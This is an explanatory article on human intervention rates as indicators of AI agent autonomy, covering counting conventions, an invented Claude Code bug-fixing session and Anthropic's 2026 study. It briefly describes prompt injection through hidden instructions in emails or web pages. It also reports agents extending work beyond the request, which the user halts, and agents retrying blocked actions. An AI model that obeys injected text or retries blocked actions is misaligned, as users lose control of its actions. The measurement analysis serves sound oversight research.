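# Human intervention rates as public indicators of AI agent autonomy

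## Agents, sessions and the ways people step in

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by operating other software, such as by searching files, running commands or sending messages. The person who set the task can stop the agent, correct it, refuse an action it is about to take, or finish the work by hand. A human intervention rate is the number of times people do these things divided by some amount of the agent's work, such as the number of tasks. Developers publish such rates, and readers often take a falling rate as a sign that the agents have become more autonomous. Whether those readers are right depends first on what the developers counted, and the terms for what they counted are less settled than they seem.

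Lassiter and Bent point out in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) that "agent" has no standard definition. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. OpenAI's definition includes independence, which makes it awkward to use when measuring independence. The simpler definition used in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is enough here: an agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions.

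### One session with a coding agent

The following session is invented, but it follows the rules of Manual mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code in this mode asks for permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or access the network.

A programmer maintains the booking site of a small ferry company. Passengers complain that their confirmation emails give the departure time an hour too early. She opens the agent in the folder that holds the site's code and asks it to find and fix the bug.

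The agent searches the code for the email template, reads the template, and then reads the file that works out the times. Each step is a tool call, meaning one action the agent takes through software. None of the three needs her permission. The fourth call would run the site's automated tests, which requires running a command, so the product pauses the agent and shows her an approval prompt, where she can allow or refuse the command. She allows it, and the test results show that the site ignores summer time.

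The agent then stops on its own to ask a clarification question. Some passengers book from abroad, so it asks whether the email should give the time at the port or the time where the passenger lives. She chooses the time at the port.

The agent's fifth call is an edit to the faulty file, which brings up a second approval prompt. She allows the edit, then turns on auto-approve for file edits only. This setting lets the agent edit files without asking, but most commands will still bring up a prompt. Next, the agent starts a subagent, a helper agent that does a delegated part of the work and returns a summary. The subagent makes five searches and reports that the public timetable has the same fault. The main agent opens the timetable's file to fix the fault there too.

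The programmer has been watching, and she knows that a colleague is rewriting the timetable this week. She presses Escape to halt the agent while it is working (an interruption) and types that it should leave the timetable alone (a correction). The agent resumes and adds a test for summer departures, which triggers no prompt because it is an edit. Its next step, running all the tests again, is a command and triggers a third prompt. She allows it. When the agent reports that it has finished, she reads the changes line by line, sends herself a trial email, and rewords one sentence of the template by hand.

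All of this is one session, a continuous piece of work with an agent. It contains nine tool calls by the main agent and five by the subagent. The number of turns depends on the definition. For its study, Anthropic timed a turn from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The following sections use this definition, which gives the ferry session three turns, ending with the question about time zones, the Escape key and the finished repair. In Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code, a turn begins when the user sends a message and ends when the agent finishes responding. An answer to a clarification question doesn't count as a new message, because the agent only pauses until the answer arrives. By this definition, the same session has two turns.

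### Who starts each event

A person started some of the events in the session, the agent started others, and the product's permission rules forced the rest. From here on, "intervention" means any act by which a person changes, stops, blocks or takes over an agent's work after the task has begun.

| Event | Who starts it | Is it an intervention? |
|---|---|---|
| The request | Person | No, the task has not begun |
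| A tool call | Agent | No |
| An approval prompt that the person allows | Product | No, the work goes on unchanged |
| An approval prompt that the person refuses | Product, though the refusal is the person's | Yes, the refusal blocks an action |
| A clarification question | Agent | No, the agent stopped itself |
| The switch to auto-approve | Person | No, it changes later prompts and leaves the work alone |
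| The Escape key and the correction | Person | Yes |
| The review | Person | Only where she changes something |

Several of these distinctions are less clear than they look in a table. Anthropic's guide for software developers lists ways to answer an approval prompt besides yes or no, such as allowing the action with changes, refusing it and suggesting another, or giving the agent an entirely new instruction. The same guide explains that approval prompts and clarification questions reach the surrounding software through one mechanism, which pauses the agent until a reply comes. A program that counted pauses without checking their type would therefore combine, in one count, approvals the product requires and questions the agent asks because it is uncertain.

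Corrections do not always interrupt the agent, either. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes two ways to redirect it. Pressing Escape cancels the running tool call, while a typed message waits until the current calls finish, and the agent then takes it into account without having stopped. If the programmer had typed a message instead, she would have steered the agent just as firmly, but a count of interruptions would not have included the correction. Her rewording of the email template is even harder to detect, because she may have done it in a text editor unconnected to the agent.

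Outside coding agents, *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) uses a narrower definition, taken from Herrmann's earlier work with a colleague. An intervention temporarily changes the behaviour of an automated process, which then carries on by itself. His example is a car that parks itself. A driver who sees a group of preschoolers coming can halt the car until they have passed, or she can take the controls and park it herself. Parking it herself is far more work, but a simple count gives both interventions the same weight. Herrmann also argues that interventions should be exceptions, and that a system whose users must step in routinely needs replacing or reconfiguring. To that extent, it is sensible to think that fewer interventions are better. But he adds that people can intervene only if they are in a position to review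 what the system does. In the ferry session, for example, the programmer stopped the agent in time because she was looking at the screen and happened to know about her colleague.

### Three senses of autonomy

"Autonomy" can refer to at least three different things about an agent. Capability is what the agent could complete unaided if allowed to. Latitude granted is how far the user and the product's settings let the agent act without asking. Autonomy exercised is how far the agent actually works without human direction in a given deployment.

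Suppose the ferry company's agent is tested on a copy of the site with every permission switched on, and it can repair the emails, the timetable and the wrong times already stored in the booking database. Those three repairs are within its capability. On the live site, the programmer lets it edit files and run tests freely, but it must ask before writing to the database, so the latitude she grants covers only the emails and the timetable. One afternoon she leaves it running and goes to a meeting. The agent repairs the emails, stops to ask a question about the timetable, and waits for two hours. The autonomy it exercised covers only the emails. Nobody intervened that afternoon, and the same would have been true if the agent had finished both jobs.

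Writers on the subject tend to pick one of these senses and call it autonomy. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement". This is close to latitude granted, and they argue that developers can set it independently of capability. A capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak agent can have a good deal if its tasks are simple and well defined. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which in practice depends on the tools an agent has. An agent that runs unsupervised in the background but can only call a calculator has high autonomy and low agency.

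Anthropic's study uses "autonomy" to mean something closer to the autonomy an agent exercises. It treats autonomy as emerging in each deployment from the model's behaviour, the way the user supervises it and the product's design, rather than as a fixed property of the model. An intervention rate depends on the same three factors. It is at best evidence about how much autonomy the agent exercised, and conclusions about the agent's capability or how much latitude users grant need further argument.

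### Five roles for the user

Scales of automation are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts companies' in-house agents by risk, traces such scales back to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea work. For its own scale, it adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, who grade an agent by its user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

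Feng and colleagues illustrate all five roles with one example, in which a user asks an agent for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The agent's model and tools stay the same throughout. As an operator, the user plans and does the research herself, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a document when she asks. As a collaborator, she edits the agent's plan, keeps some of the tasks for herself and can take over the agent's tasks at any time. As a consultant, she lets the agent lead and gives it her preferences and expert knowledge when it asks. She can pause the agent and request changes, but she may not be able to take over the work directly.

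In the Knight First Amendment Institute's web edition of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, the user has less to do at the two highest levels. An approver hears from the agent only when it cannot get past an obstacle alone, such as when it needs a password or her consent to a consequential step. An observer can read the activity log, but her only control is an emergency off-switch.

At the observer level, the intervention count will be close to zero however well the agent works, because the user can intervene only by switching it off. Contact between user and agent also doesn't fall steadily as autonomy rises. Feng and colleagues place the most frequent back-and-forth at the second level, because at the first, the operator level, the agent mostly waits for the user to call on it. A rate that counted every exchange could therefore rise as a product moved from the first level to the second.

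Real sessions also mix the roles. The ferry programmer acted as a consultant on time zones, as an approver when the tests ran, and more like a collaborator when she stopped the agent at the timetable. The five levels describe how a developer designed an agent, so a single session may not fit any of them.

### Why developers count interventions

Before release, developers mostly test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored by how many the agent completes. These tests measure capability, but they usually leave out the user, and so also the questions, refusals and corrections that make up much of a session like the one above. The outcome also has no real consequences. Anthropic makes this point about the work of METR, an organisation that estimates how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete. Anthropic says the estimate describes an idealised setting with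 no human interaction and no real-world consequences.

Feng and colleagues propose a test that would come closer. In their procedure, set out for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it falls short of a chosen pass mark, a standby user offers approvals and refusals in the next round, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent passes. The least involvement with which it passes determines its level. This would measure how much help an agent needs, but not how much people give it in ordinary use, which may well be more or less than it needs.

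Logs of ordinary use already exist. Claude Code saves every message, tool call and result to a file during a session. Anthropic's guide to monitoring the product shows that organisations can also record how long an action waits for a permission decision separately from how long it takes to run. Another log format that Anthropic documents records whether each permission request was accepted or refused, and the source of the decision, so an analyst can tell a user's refusal from one made by a rule in the settings. Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* makes much the same distinction for Cowork, another of the company's agent products: the user approved the action, the user rejected it, or it ran automatically under existing permissions.

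That last category grows as users and products give agents more latitude. It can also grow without any decision by the user. For example, newer versions of Claude Code start by default in auto mode, where a second model checks actions instead of the user. An entry for an approved action looks the same whether the person studied the command or approved it out of habit.

Counting interventions is easy for a company that runs the product but much harder for one that only supplies the model. When other firms build agents on Anthropic's models, Anthropic sees the individual tool calls but cannot reliably group them into sessions, and people may review the results in a system that Anthropic cannot observe.

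## Counting interventions per session, per turn, per tool call and per task

An intervention rate is a fraction, and whoever publishes one chooses both halves of it. Take the bottom half first. If a month of logs holds I interventions, S sessions, T turns, C tool calls and H hours of work by the agent, then:

- interventions per session = I / S
- interventions per turn = I / T
- interventions per tool call = I / C
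- interventions per hour = I / H

Another statistic is the share of tasks with an intervention. If people gave the agent K tasks and stepped in at least once on M of them, the share is M / K. OpenAI has reported figures of this kind for its research agents. The *Agent Autonomy Score* from VirtusLab, a software consultancy, is 1 − M / K, the percentage of tasks in which nobody intervened. In both measures, a task with one correction counts the same as a task with thirty.

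Intervention rates can also be averaged in two ways. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) defines interventions per step as the total interventions in a set of runs divided by the total steps, so long runs weigh more than short ones. An analyst could instead average the sessions' individual rates, which gives every session the same weight. Suppose one session has 1 intervention in 2 turns and another has 2 interventions in 98 turns. The first method gives 3 interventions in 100 turns, or 3%. The second gives 26%, the average of 50% and about 2%.

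### One log, opposite trends

Suppose a company compares two months of its own logs. The figures are invented.

| | Month A | Month B |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 100 | 100 |
| Turns | 1,000 | 500 |
| Tool calls | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Interventions | 300 | 250 |
| Interventions per session | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Interventions per turn | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Interventions per 1,000 tool calls | 15 | 6.25 |

People intervened less per session, much less per tool call, and a good deal more per turn. All three rates are correct. They diverge because the shape of the work changed. In month A the average session had ten turns of 20 tool calls each, and in month B it had five turns of 80. A simple identity connects the rates:

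interventions per session = interventions per turn × turns per session

For month A this is 0.30 × 10 = 3.0, and for month B it is 0.50 × 5 = 2.5. The number of turns halved, which more than offset the higher rate per turn.

The agent in month B made 160 tool calls for each intervention, up from 67, but this doesn't establish that it was more autonomous, because tool calls don't measure achievement. An agent that opens the same file four times makes four calls, and nothing in the log shows whether the extra 20,000 calls got anything done. A company that publishes the four totals, rather than only one rate, lets readers work out every rate and see how the pattern of work changed.

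*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that 68% of the deployed agents in its survey run for fewer than 10 steps before they require human intervention, and 47% for fewer than 5. It attributes these low numbers to teams deliberately constraining their agents for the sake of reliability, so the figures mostly measure how much autonomy teams allow their agents.

The choice of denominator can change whether interventions appear to fall. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that detects when a coding agent is going wrong and corrects its course. In a live test with a control group, engineers intervened 4.2% less per session when the system was on, which the paper interprets as a sign that the agent worked more autonomously. The agent also used 5.3% fewer tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per session and ran for 4.3% less time, though the drop in running time could be due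 to chance (p = 0.073). Dividing average interventions per session by average running time and by average token use shows that interventions per hour hardly changed and interventions per token rose by about 1%.

The rate per session is probably the most reliable here. If the two groups of engineers brought similar work to the agent over the same period, their sessions are comparable. There is no such basis for comparing sessions in month A with those in month B.

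Another weakness of hourly rates is that they depend on the model's speed. Anthropic offers a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that generates output 2.5 times as fast. If an agent spent all its time generating output, and users stepped in at the same points of the same tasks, switching to this mode would raise interventions per hour 2.5-fold with no change in anyone's behaviour. Hourly rates should also exclude time the agent spends waiting for a user's answer, because long waits would lower the rate.

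Counts of turns and tool calls also depend on conventions. The ferry programmer interrupted her agent once, which is one interruption in three turns by the definition in Anthropic's study, or one in two by the glossary for Claude Code. It is one in nine tool calls, or one in fourteen if the analyst includes the subagent's searches. If a turn ends whenever the user interrupts, each interruption also adds a turn to the denominator once the work resumes. In a job that would otherwise take one turn, one interruption gives a rate of 1 in 2 and two give 2 in 3, so doubling the interruptions raises the rate by only a third.

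### From turns to sessions

A rate per turn usually looks much smaller than the share of sessions in which somebody stepped in. If p is the chance of an intervention in any one turn, the chance of none in that turn is 1 − p. If the turns are independent of each other, the chance of none in n turns is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each turn independently has a 5% chance of being interrupted, a ten-turn session has a 40% chance of at least one interruption. At 9% per turn, the chance is 61%. New users of Claude Code interrupt it in roughly 5% of turns, and experienced users in roughly 9%. The same log could therefore be described as "users interrupt 5% of turns" or "users interrupt two sessions in five", although the first description makes the agent sound far more autonomous.

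Session length matters as much as p. At 5% per turn, users interrupt 64% of 20-turn sessions, a larger share than of ten-turn sessions at 9%. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from public code repositories. Users wrote a median of 1 message per session with OpenAI's Codex, 5 with Claude Code and 8 with OpenCode. If each message opened one turn and users of all three products interrupted 5% of turns, they would interrupt 5%, 23% and 34% of sessions of those lengths. Ranking the products' autonomy by these percentages would only rank them by conversation length.

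In real logs, however, turns are not independent, partly because people differ in how they intervene. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, asked 20 people to complete 20 web tasks each with an agent's help, and sorted them into four groups by how they intervened. Hands-off users rarely intervened. Hands-on users intervened often and took many steps themselves. Takeover users intervened late and tended to keep control, while collaborative users intervened briefly and then handed the work back. If half of all users never intervene and the other half intervene in 10% of turns, the average is still 5%, but only 33% of ten-turn sessions contain an intervention, compared with the 40% that the formula gives. The share is lower because the interventions are concentrated in the same people's sessions.

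Breakdowns between developer and agent also cluster. Tang and colleagues found that they persist across neighbouring sessions in the same repository, and they presumably persist from one turn to the next.

Sessions also vary in length. If half have 1 turn and half have 19, the average is ten, but with a 5% chance of intervention on each turn, only 34% of sessions contain one. Interventions can also affect session length, since a user who stops the agent may abandon the session. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had opted into public logging. They read the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings and found that an interruption commonly ended the session before the agent had delivered anything useful.

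Most of these effects make the true share of sessions lower than the formula's estimate. A successful correction could raise it by making the next intervention less likely at first, which spreads interventions out. The 40% and 61% figures are best read as illustrations of scale. A developer who has the session logs can count the sessions directly.

A reader also cannot work out the share of sessions with an intervention from the average number per session. Month A's 300 interventions might be three in each of its 100 sessions, a share of 100%, or thirty in each of ten sessions and none in the other ninety, a share of 10%.

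### Long runs and long tails

For other firms' agents, Anthropic samples individual tool calls instead of sessions. It acknowledges that this over-represents deployments that make many calls in sequence. For example, if a person watches each of 99 runs of 10 tool calls, and nobody watches one run of 990 calls, then 99% of runs are supervised but only 50% of calls are. The share of runs is the better measure of how people usually supervise agents, while the share of calls better measures how much of what agents do is supervised.

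Samples of turns over-represent long sessions for the same reason. In the example with sessions of 1 and 19 turns, 95% of turns come from the 19-turn sessions.

Averages raise a different problem because agents' work is extremely uneven. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds, and nine in ten ended within 90 seconds. One turn in a thousand lasted at least 55 minutes, about 165 times the median.

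Interventions may be spread just as unevenly across sessions. Suppose that in month A, 95 of the 100 sessions had one intervention each and the other five had 41 each, for a total of 300. In month B, 95 sessions again had one each, but the other five had 31 each, for a total of 250. The mean fell from 3.0 to 2.5, but the typical user saw no change because the whole drop came from five sessions. The mean would have fallen by the same amount if users had given up on the five worst jobs a little earlier. Publishing the median, which stayed at 1, next to the mean would alert readers that the typical session had not changed.

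### What goes on top of the fraction

Changing the numerator can affect an intervention rate more than changing the denominator. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in 45.7%. Pushing back meant sending a message after the agent had finished to correct it, reject its work or report a failure. The categories do not overlap, so the intervention rate is 4.5% if only interruptions count and 50.2% if pushback counts too. The dataset holds about 229,000 user prompts, roughly 13 per session. If the Claude Code percentages held throughout, there would be about 0.6 interruptions per session, or more than six interventions of both kinds.

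A program can count interruptions by finding recorded events, but counting pushback requires deciding what a message means. If the ferry programmer had written "put the port's name in the subject line" after the agent finished, she might have been making a new request or complaining that the agent had forgotten something she thought obvious. Baumann and colleagues use a language model to make these decisions, and they tested it against human labels.

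Tang and colleagues also used a language model, which first extracted 29,896 breakdowns that seemed to have drawn a correction or an objection from the developer, or 1.45 per session. A second pass discarded every record that the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118, or 0.78 per session. Human annotators judged 93% of a sample of 200 remaining records to be genuine, so the stricter count is the better one. But a team that skipped the second pass could have published nearly double the rate from the same logs.

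Both counts miss what people do outside the conversation. Tang and colleagues say they cannot see when a developer silently rejects the agent's work or edits the code directly. Baumann and colleagues can see some of this because their logs connect each session to the code the developer finally saved in the project's history. Only 59.4% of the agent-written code was saved there. Developers chose not to keep most of the rest, which they can do without sending the agent a message.

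Published definitions of an intervention also disagree on whether several other events count. *AI Agent Systems* lists manual approval, correction and rollback (undoing what the agent did). *SEA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents meant to improve from one task to the next, counts manual corrections, rollbacks and interventions the user initiates during the task. VirtusLab suggests a wider list that includes answering the agent's questions, editing its code, fixing a failed test so that it can continue, and revising the task midway. These definitions give the following counts for the ferry session if the Escape key and the typed correction are treated as one event.

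| Definition | What it counts in the ferry session | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptions only | The Escape key | 1 |
| *SEA-Eval* | The Escape key; the rewording came after the agent had finished | 1 |
| Any act that changes, stops, blocks or takes over the work | The Escape key and the rewording by hand | 2 |
| VirtusLab | The answer about time zones, the changed instruction and the rewording | 3 |
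| *AI Agent Systems* | Three approvals, the correction and the rewording | 5 |

With nine tool calls by the main agent, the rate is between 11% and 56%, depending on the definition. The definitions would also differ on a refused approval. It is an intervention in the sense used here, but it isn't an interruption, and VirtusLab's list doesn't include it. Under *SEA-Eval* it is doubtful, because the product, not the user, initiated the exchange.

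Guo and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by looking at who is acting. They define an intervention as an unbroken stretch of steps taken by the human, and calculate its frequency (stretches divided by all steps), intensity (human steps divided by agent steps) and handback rate (the share of stretches after which the agent acts again). When an agent takes eight steps and a person takes two, the frequency is 1 in 10 if the person's steps are consecutive and 2 in 10 if the agent acts between them. The intensity is 0.25 in both cases. Unlike a plain count, the handback rate distinguishes a user who nudges the agent and lets it continue from one who gives up and finishes the job herself. But a person who only types advice takes no steps on the page, so these measures would miss most of what happens in a coding session.

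### Completion within a budget of approvals

None of these rates shows whether the agent finished the work. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) includes success in its score. It replays recorded coding sessions with new agents and a simulated user, then multiplies the share of goals the new agent meets by (r + 1) / (s + 1), where r is the number of messages the real user sent after the opening request and s is the number the simulated user sends. Every message counts, whether it is an objection or an answer to a question.

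If the real user sent five messages, an agent that meets 90% of the goals after five messages scores 0.9, and an agent that meets only 60% after two scores 1.2. Whether a user would prefer the worse result in exchange for sending three fewer messages depends on the task, but the formula ranks the second agent higher regardless of the task.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, keep success and human involvement apart. Their subject is prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. Their agents label data as trusted or untrusted, and a fixed policy checks each tool call against the labels. A call that fails the check needs a person's approval. If v is the number of such calls in a run, the task completion rate with at most k human interventions is

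TCR@k = tasks completed with v ≤ k / all tasks

TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent completes with no approvals. As k grows, TCR@k rises to the ordinary completion rate. A companion measure, the human-in-the-loop load, is the sum of v over all completed tasks.

In an invented example, an agent attempts ten tasks and completes eight. Four of these need no approval, two need one each, one needs three and one needs ten. TCR@0 is then 40%, TCR@1 is 60%, TCR@3 is 70% and TCR@10 is 80%, and the load is 15. This curve is more informative than any single rate because it shows how many more tasks the agent completes as more approvals are allowed.

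Kolluri and colleagues tested several designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the model, a basic agent that asked before every consequential action had a load of 48.2. When they added the policy check, so that the agent asked only about calls that failed it, the load fell to 32.4 and the agent completed as many tasks. Their own design, Prudentia, also uses the policy when planning. It completed 59.1% of the tasks without any approval, against 24.3% for the basic agent. The model was the same throughout, so these gains come from the rules about when to ask and from planning around those rules, not from a more capable model.

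Part of the gain also comes from asking the human larger questions. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with a ten-item to-do list, where each item requires a consequential action. The user can approve the ten actions one by one, or vouch for the email once and let all ten go ahead. Vouching for the email reduces the count from ten to one, but the user has still authorised every action, and she now has to judge the whole list before seeing any of the actions.

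TCR@k counts the calls in a benchmark run that would have required approval and assumes, without using real supervisors, that a human would have approved them. It therefore includes approvals that leave the work unchanged but excludes interventions such as a programmer pressing Escape to interrupt the agent. Kolluri and colleagues accept that their checks can replace human approval only where its purpose is security. A person may still be needed to catch an agent that has misunderstood the task.

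The load is flawed because an agent can lower it by failing a task. If the agent in the invented example had failed the task that needed ten approvals, its load would have dropped from 15 to 5. Kolluri and colleagues leave out failed tasks because in most of them the agent kept retrying blocked actions, and a real user would have stopped it. But the load should always appear with the completion rate.

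### Mandatory gates per decision

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular LLM Agents*, a survey of agents for chemistry, propose a rate built on what the workflow demands of people:

mandatory intervention rate = mandatory human gates / consequential decisions

A mandatory gate is a point that the ordinary workflow cannot pass without a human. Watching the agent, inspecting its results afterwards, setting limits at the start and pressing an emergency stop do not count if the agent could have carried on without them. If an agent makes twenty consequential decisions in planning and running an experiment, and a chemist must sign off on two of them, the rate is 10%.

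This comes close to measuring latitude granted. Its advantage over a count of interventions is that the chemist can't lower it by losing interest, because a gate still counts even if she approves everything. For the same reason, it measures little of how well the agent performs. If she watches the robot all day and stops it five times to prevent an accident, the rate doesn't change. In the ferry session, the approval prompts for consequential actions would count as gates and uses of the Escape key would not, which is nearly the reverse of an intervention count.

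The denominator also depends on judgments about which decisions are consequential and where one ends and the next begins. An analyst who counts "choose the reaction conditions" as one decision will get a higher rate than one who counts temperature, solvent and duration separately, even for the same laboratory.

Finally, the rate gives every approval gate the same weight. AutoLabs, one of the systems in the survey, writes and corrects its own protocols for laboratory hardware, but a person must verify each protocol before the instruments run it. This is one gate among many decisions, so the rate would be low. Li and colleagues still place AutoLabs on the second of their four levels of autonomy, below the systems that carry out experiments themselves, because it cannot act on the physical world without that verification.

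## What Anthropic's study of Claude Code found

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published on 18 February 2026, reports two of the rates described above, interruptions per turn and interventions per session. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupted the agent in a larger share of turns than beginners did, but Anthropic's own employees intervened fewer times per session in December 2025 than in August. Anthropic attributed both results to people giving the agent more autonomy, and concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than they were exercising.

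### Whole sessions and isolated tool calls

Because Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, the researchers could follow a session from the first request to the last reply, time each turn, see whether auto-approve was on, and count interruptions. But the data come from a single product, which people use overwhelmingly for software engineering.

For breadth, the researchers studied a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public API, which other companies use to build agents on Anthropic's models. Each call came with its context, such as the conversation up to that point. Anthropic cannot reliably group these calls into sessions, so it estimated the share of calls in which a human was involved.

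Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying conversations, so Claude judged how complex a task was, whether it succeeded, whether a human was in the loop, and why a user had stopped the agent. Claude could also answer that something was impossible to infer, and Anthropic checked its answers against internal data where it could. The figures on complexity, success and human involvement deserve more caution than those on turn lengths and interruption rates, which need only time stamps and recorded events, because they rely on a Claude model's judgment of work done by Claude models.

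### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic plotted the behaviour of users who had signed up after 19 September 2025 against the number of sessions each had completed. Users with about ten sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. Use of full auto-approve, which lets the agent act without approval for each action, also rose with experience, from about 20% of the time among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions.

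"Experienced" here means a very heavy user. The study came out 152 days after 19 September, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

People who trust the agent enough to stop approving each action also interrupt it more. Anthropic's explanation is that they have changed how they supervise it. Beginners rarely need to stop the agent midway because they check each action before it happens. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

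If the ferry company's programmer had kept approving every edit, the agent's attempt to change the timetable would have brought up a prompt, and she would have refused it. Because she had switched on auto-approve for edits, no prompt was due, and she pressed Escape instead. Her objection was the same in both cases, but only pressing Escape is an interruption. If the study's count leaves out refused prompts, part of the rise from 5% to 9% may come from users pressing Escape where they would previously have refused a prompt. Total interventions could then have stayed flat or even fallen.

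Anthropic offers other explanations too. Experienced users may have better instincts about when the agent needs them, or they may give it harder tasks, which require more human input. The product's default settings at the time also pushed beginners towards approving each action. Anthropic expects the interruption rate to level off eventually. It says this may already be happening among the most experienced users, though there are too few of them to be sure.

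Under all of these explanations, a higher interruption rate is compatible with more autonomy. The users who interrupted most also gave the agent the most latitude, on average. Someone who saw only the interruption rates and took fewer interruptions to mean more autonomy would have concluded that the agent worked most independently for beginners, even though most of their sessions did not run on full auto-approve.

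The two curves are averages, so they don't show that the same people did both. Both averages could rise even if one group of experienced users auto-approved everything and never interrupted, while another approved by hand and interrupted constantly. Comparing interruption rates in sessions with and without auto-approve would show whether Anthropic's explanation holds for individual users.

### A slight rise or nearly double

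Anthropic's headline for this finding is that experienced users "interrupt more often". The Decoder's news article about the study, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, says in its subheading that experienced users don't intervene much more often, and the article notes that even they leave more than 90% of turns alone. *Anthropic's Agent Autonomy study*, from Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, says the same users interrupt "almost twice as often".

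Beginners interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns, or once every 20, and experienced users in about 9%, or once every 11. This difference can accurately be described as a rise of four percentage points, an increase of 80%, or a fall from 95% to 91% in the share of turns without an interruption.

The rise in interruptions looks larger per session than per turn. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026), Anthropic's follow-up based on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, puts a typical session at about four turns. If turns were independent, 19% of four-turn sessions would contain an interruption at the beginners' rate and 31% at the experienced users' rate.

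"Nearly double" better describes how people's behaviour changes with practice, while The Decoder's reading better describes how much of the agent's work goes undisturbed. But The Decoder's subheading is about intervening in general, and interrupting is only one way to intervene. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, users corrected or rejected finished work about ten times as often as they interrupted work in progress. The interruption rate cannot show whether these corrections and rejections become more or less common with experience.

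### The agent's questions and the user's interruptions

Claude Code also stops of its own accord to ask for clarification. Anthropic makes two comparisons about these questions that are easy to confuse, because both concern the most complex tasks and both come out at "more than twice as often":

- Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones.
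- In its summary of the main findings, Anthropic also reports that, when the work is hardest, the agent's questions outnumber users' interruptions by more than two to one.

Neither follows from the other. Suppose the agent asks a question in 4% of turns on the simplest tasks and in 10% on the hardest. Questions have then increased 2.5-fold. If users interrupt 4% of turns on the hardest tasks, questions also outnumber interruptions by 2.5 to 1. If users interrupt 8% of those turns, questions are only 1.25 times as common as interruptions, although the comparison between hard and simple tasks is unchanged. (These percentages are invented.)

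Claude asked more questions as tasks became more complex, which suggests that it may have some sense of its own uncertainty. Anthropic notes that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent presents a plan before acting on it, may affect the result. Users also interrupted it more often on more complex tasks, but Claude's questions increased faster.

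Claude also sorted the reasons for stopping, using a sample of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. These were the most common:

| Why Claude Code stopped itself | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
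| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue on their own | 7% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements midway | 5% |

In about a third of interruptions, the user supplied context or a correction, which is probably what most people imagine when they read an interruption rate. In another 19%, the user had enough help, wanted to do the next step personally or had changed the requirements, so the agent may have done nothing wrong. Some of the agent's own stops also have little to do with uncertainty. Even a very capable agent has to ask for a password it lacks. The listed reasons cover 92% of the agent's stops but only 68% of interruptions.

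An independent dataset contradicts the claim that questions outnumber interruptions. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. They describe the gap between their figure for questions and Anthropic's as surprising.

The difference may come partly from what each team counted. Baumann and colleagues' example of a clarification question is one asked through a dedicated tool that gives the user structured options. Anthropic's category is probably wider, because the reasons in its table include requests for test results and passwords, which an agent can make in ordinary text at the end of a turn.

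Plans are another borderline case. In 14.7% of interrupted turns in the same dataset, the last tool call before the interruption was the one that ends planning, though that tool accounts for only 0.1% of all calls. A user who stops the agent at that point is responding to a plan the agent has just finished, so an analyst could reasonably attribute the stop to either the user or the agent. If the 14.7% also holds for Claude Code and these stops count as the agent's, questions and interruptions each come to a little under 4% of turns.

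That would still be far from two to one. The users also differ. The developers in Baumann and colleagues' dataset chose to publish their session logs, and about 16% of the sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the logging tool. The dataset also excludes sessions whose work the user abandoned entirely. Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interactive sessions is much larger and covers ordinary users, but outsiders can't re-examine it. For now, the claim that Claude Code stops itself more often than people stop it depends on Anthropic's definition of a stop.

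### Human involvement in other companies' agents

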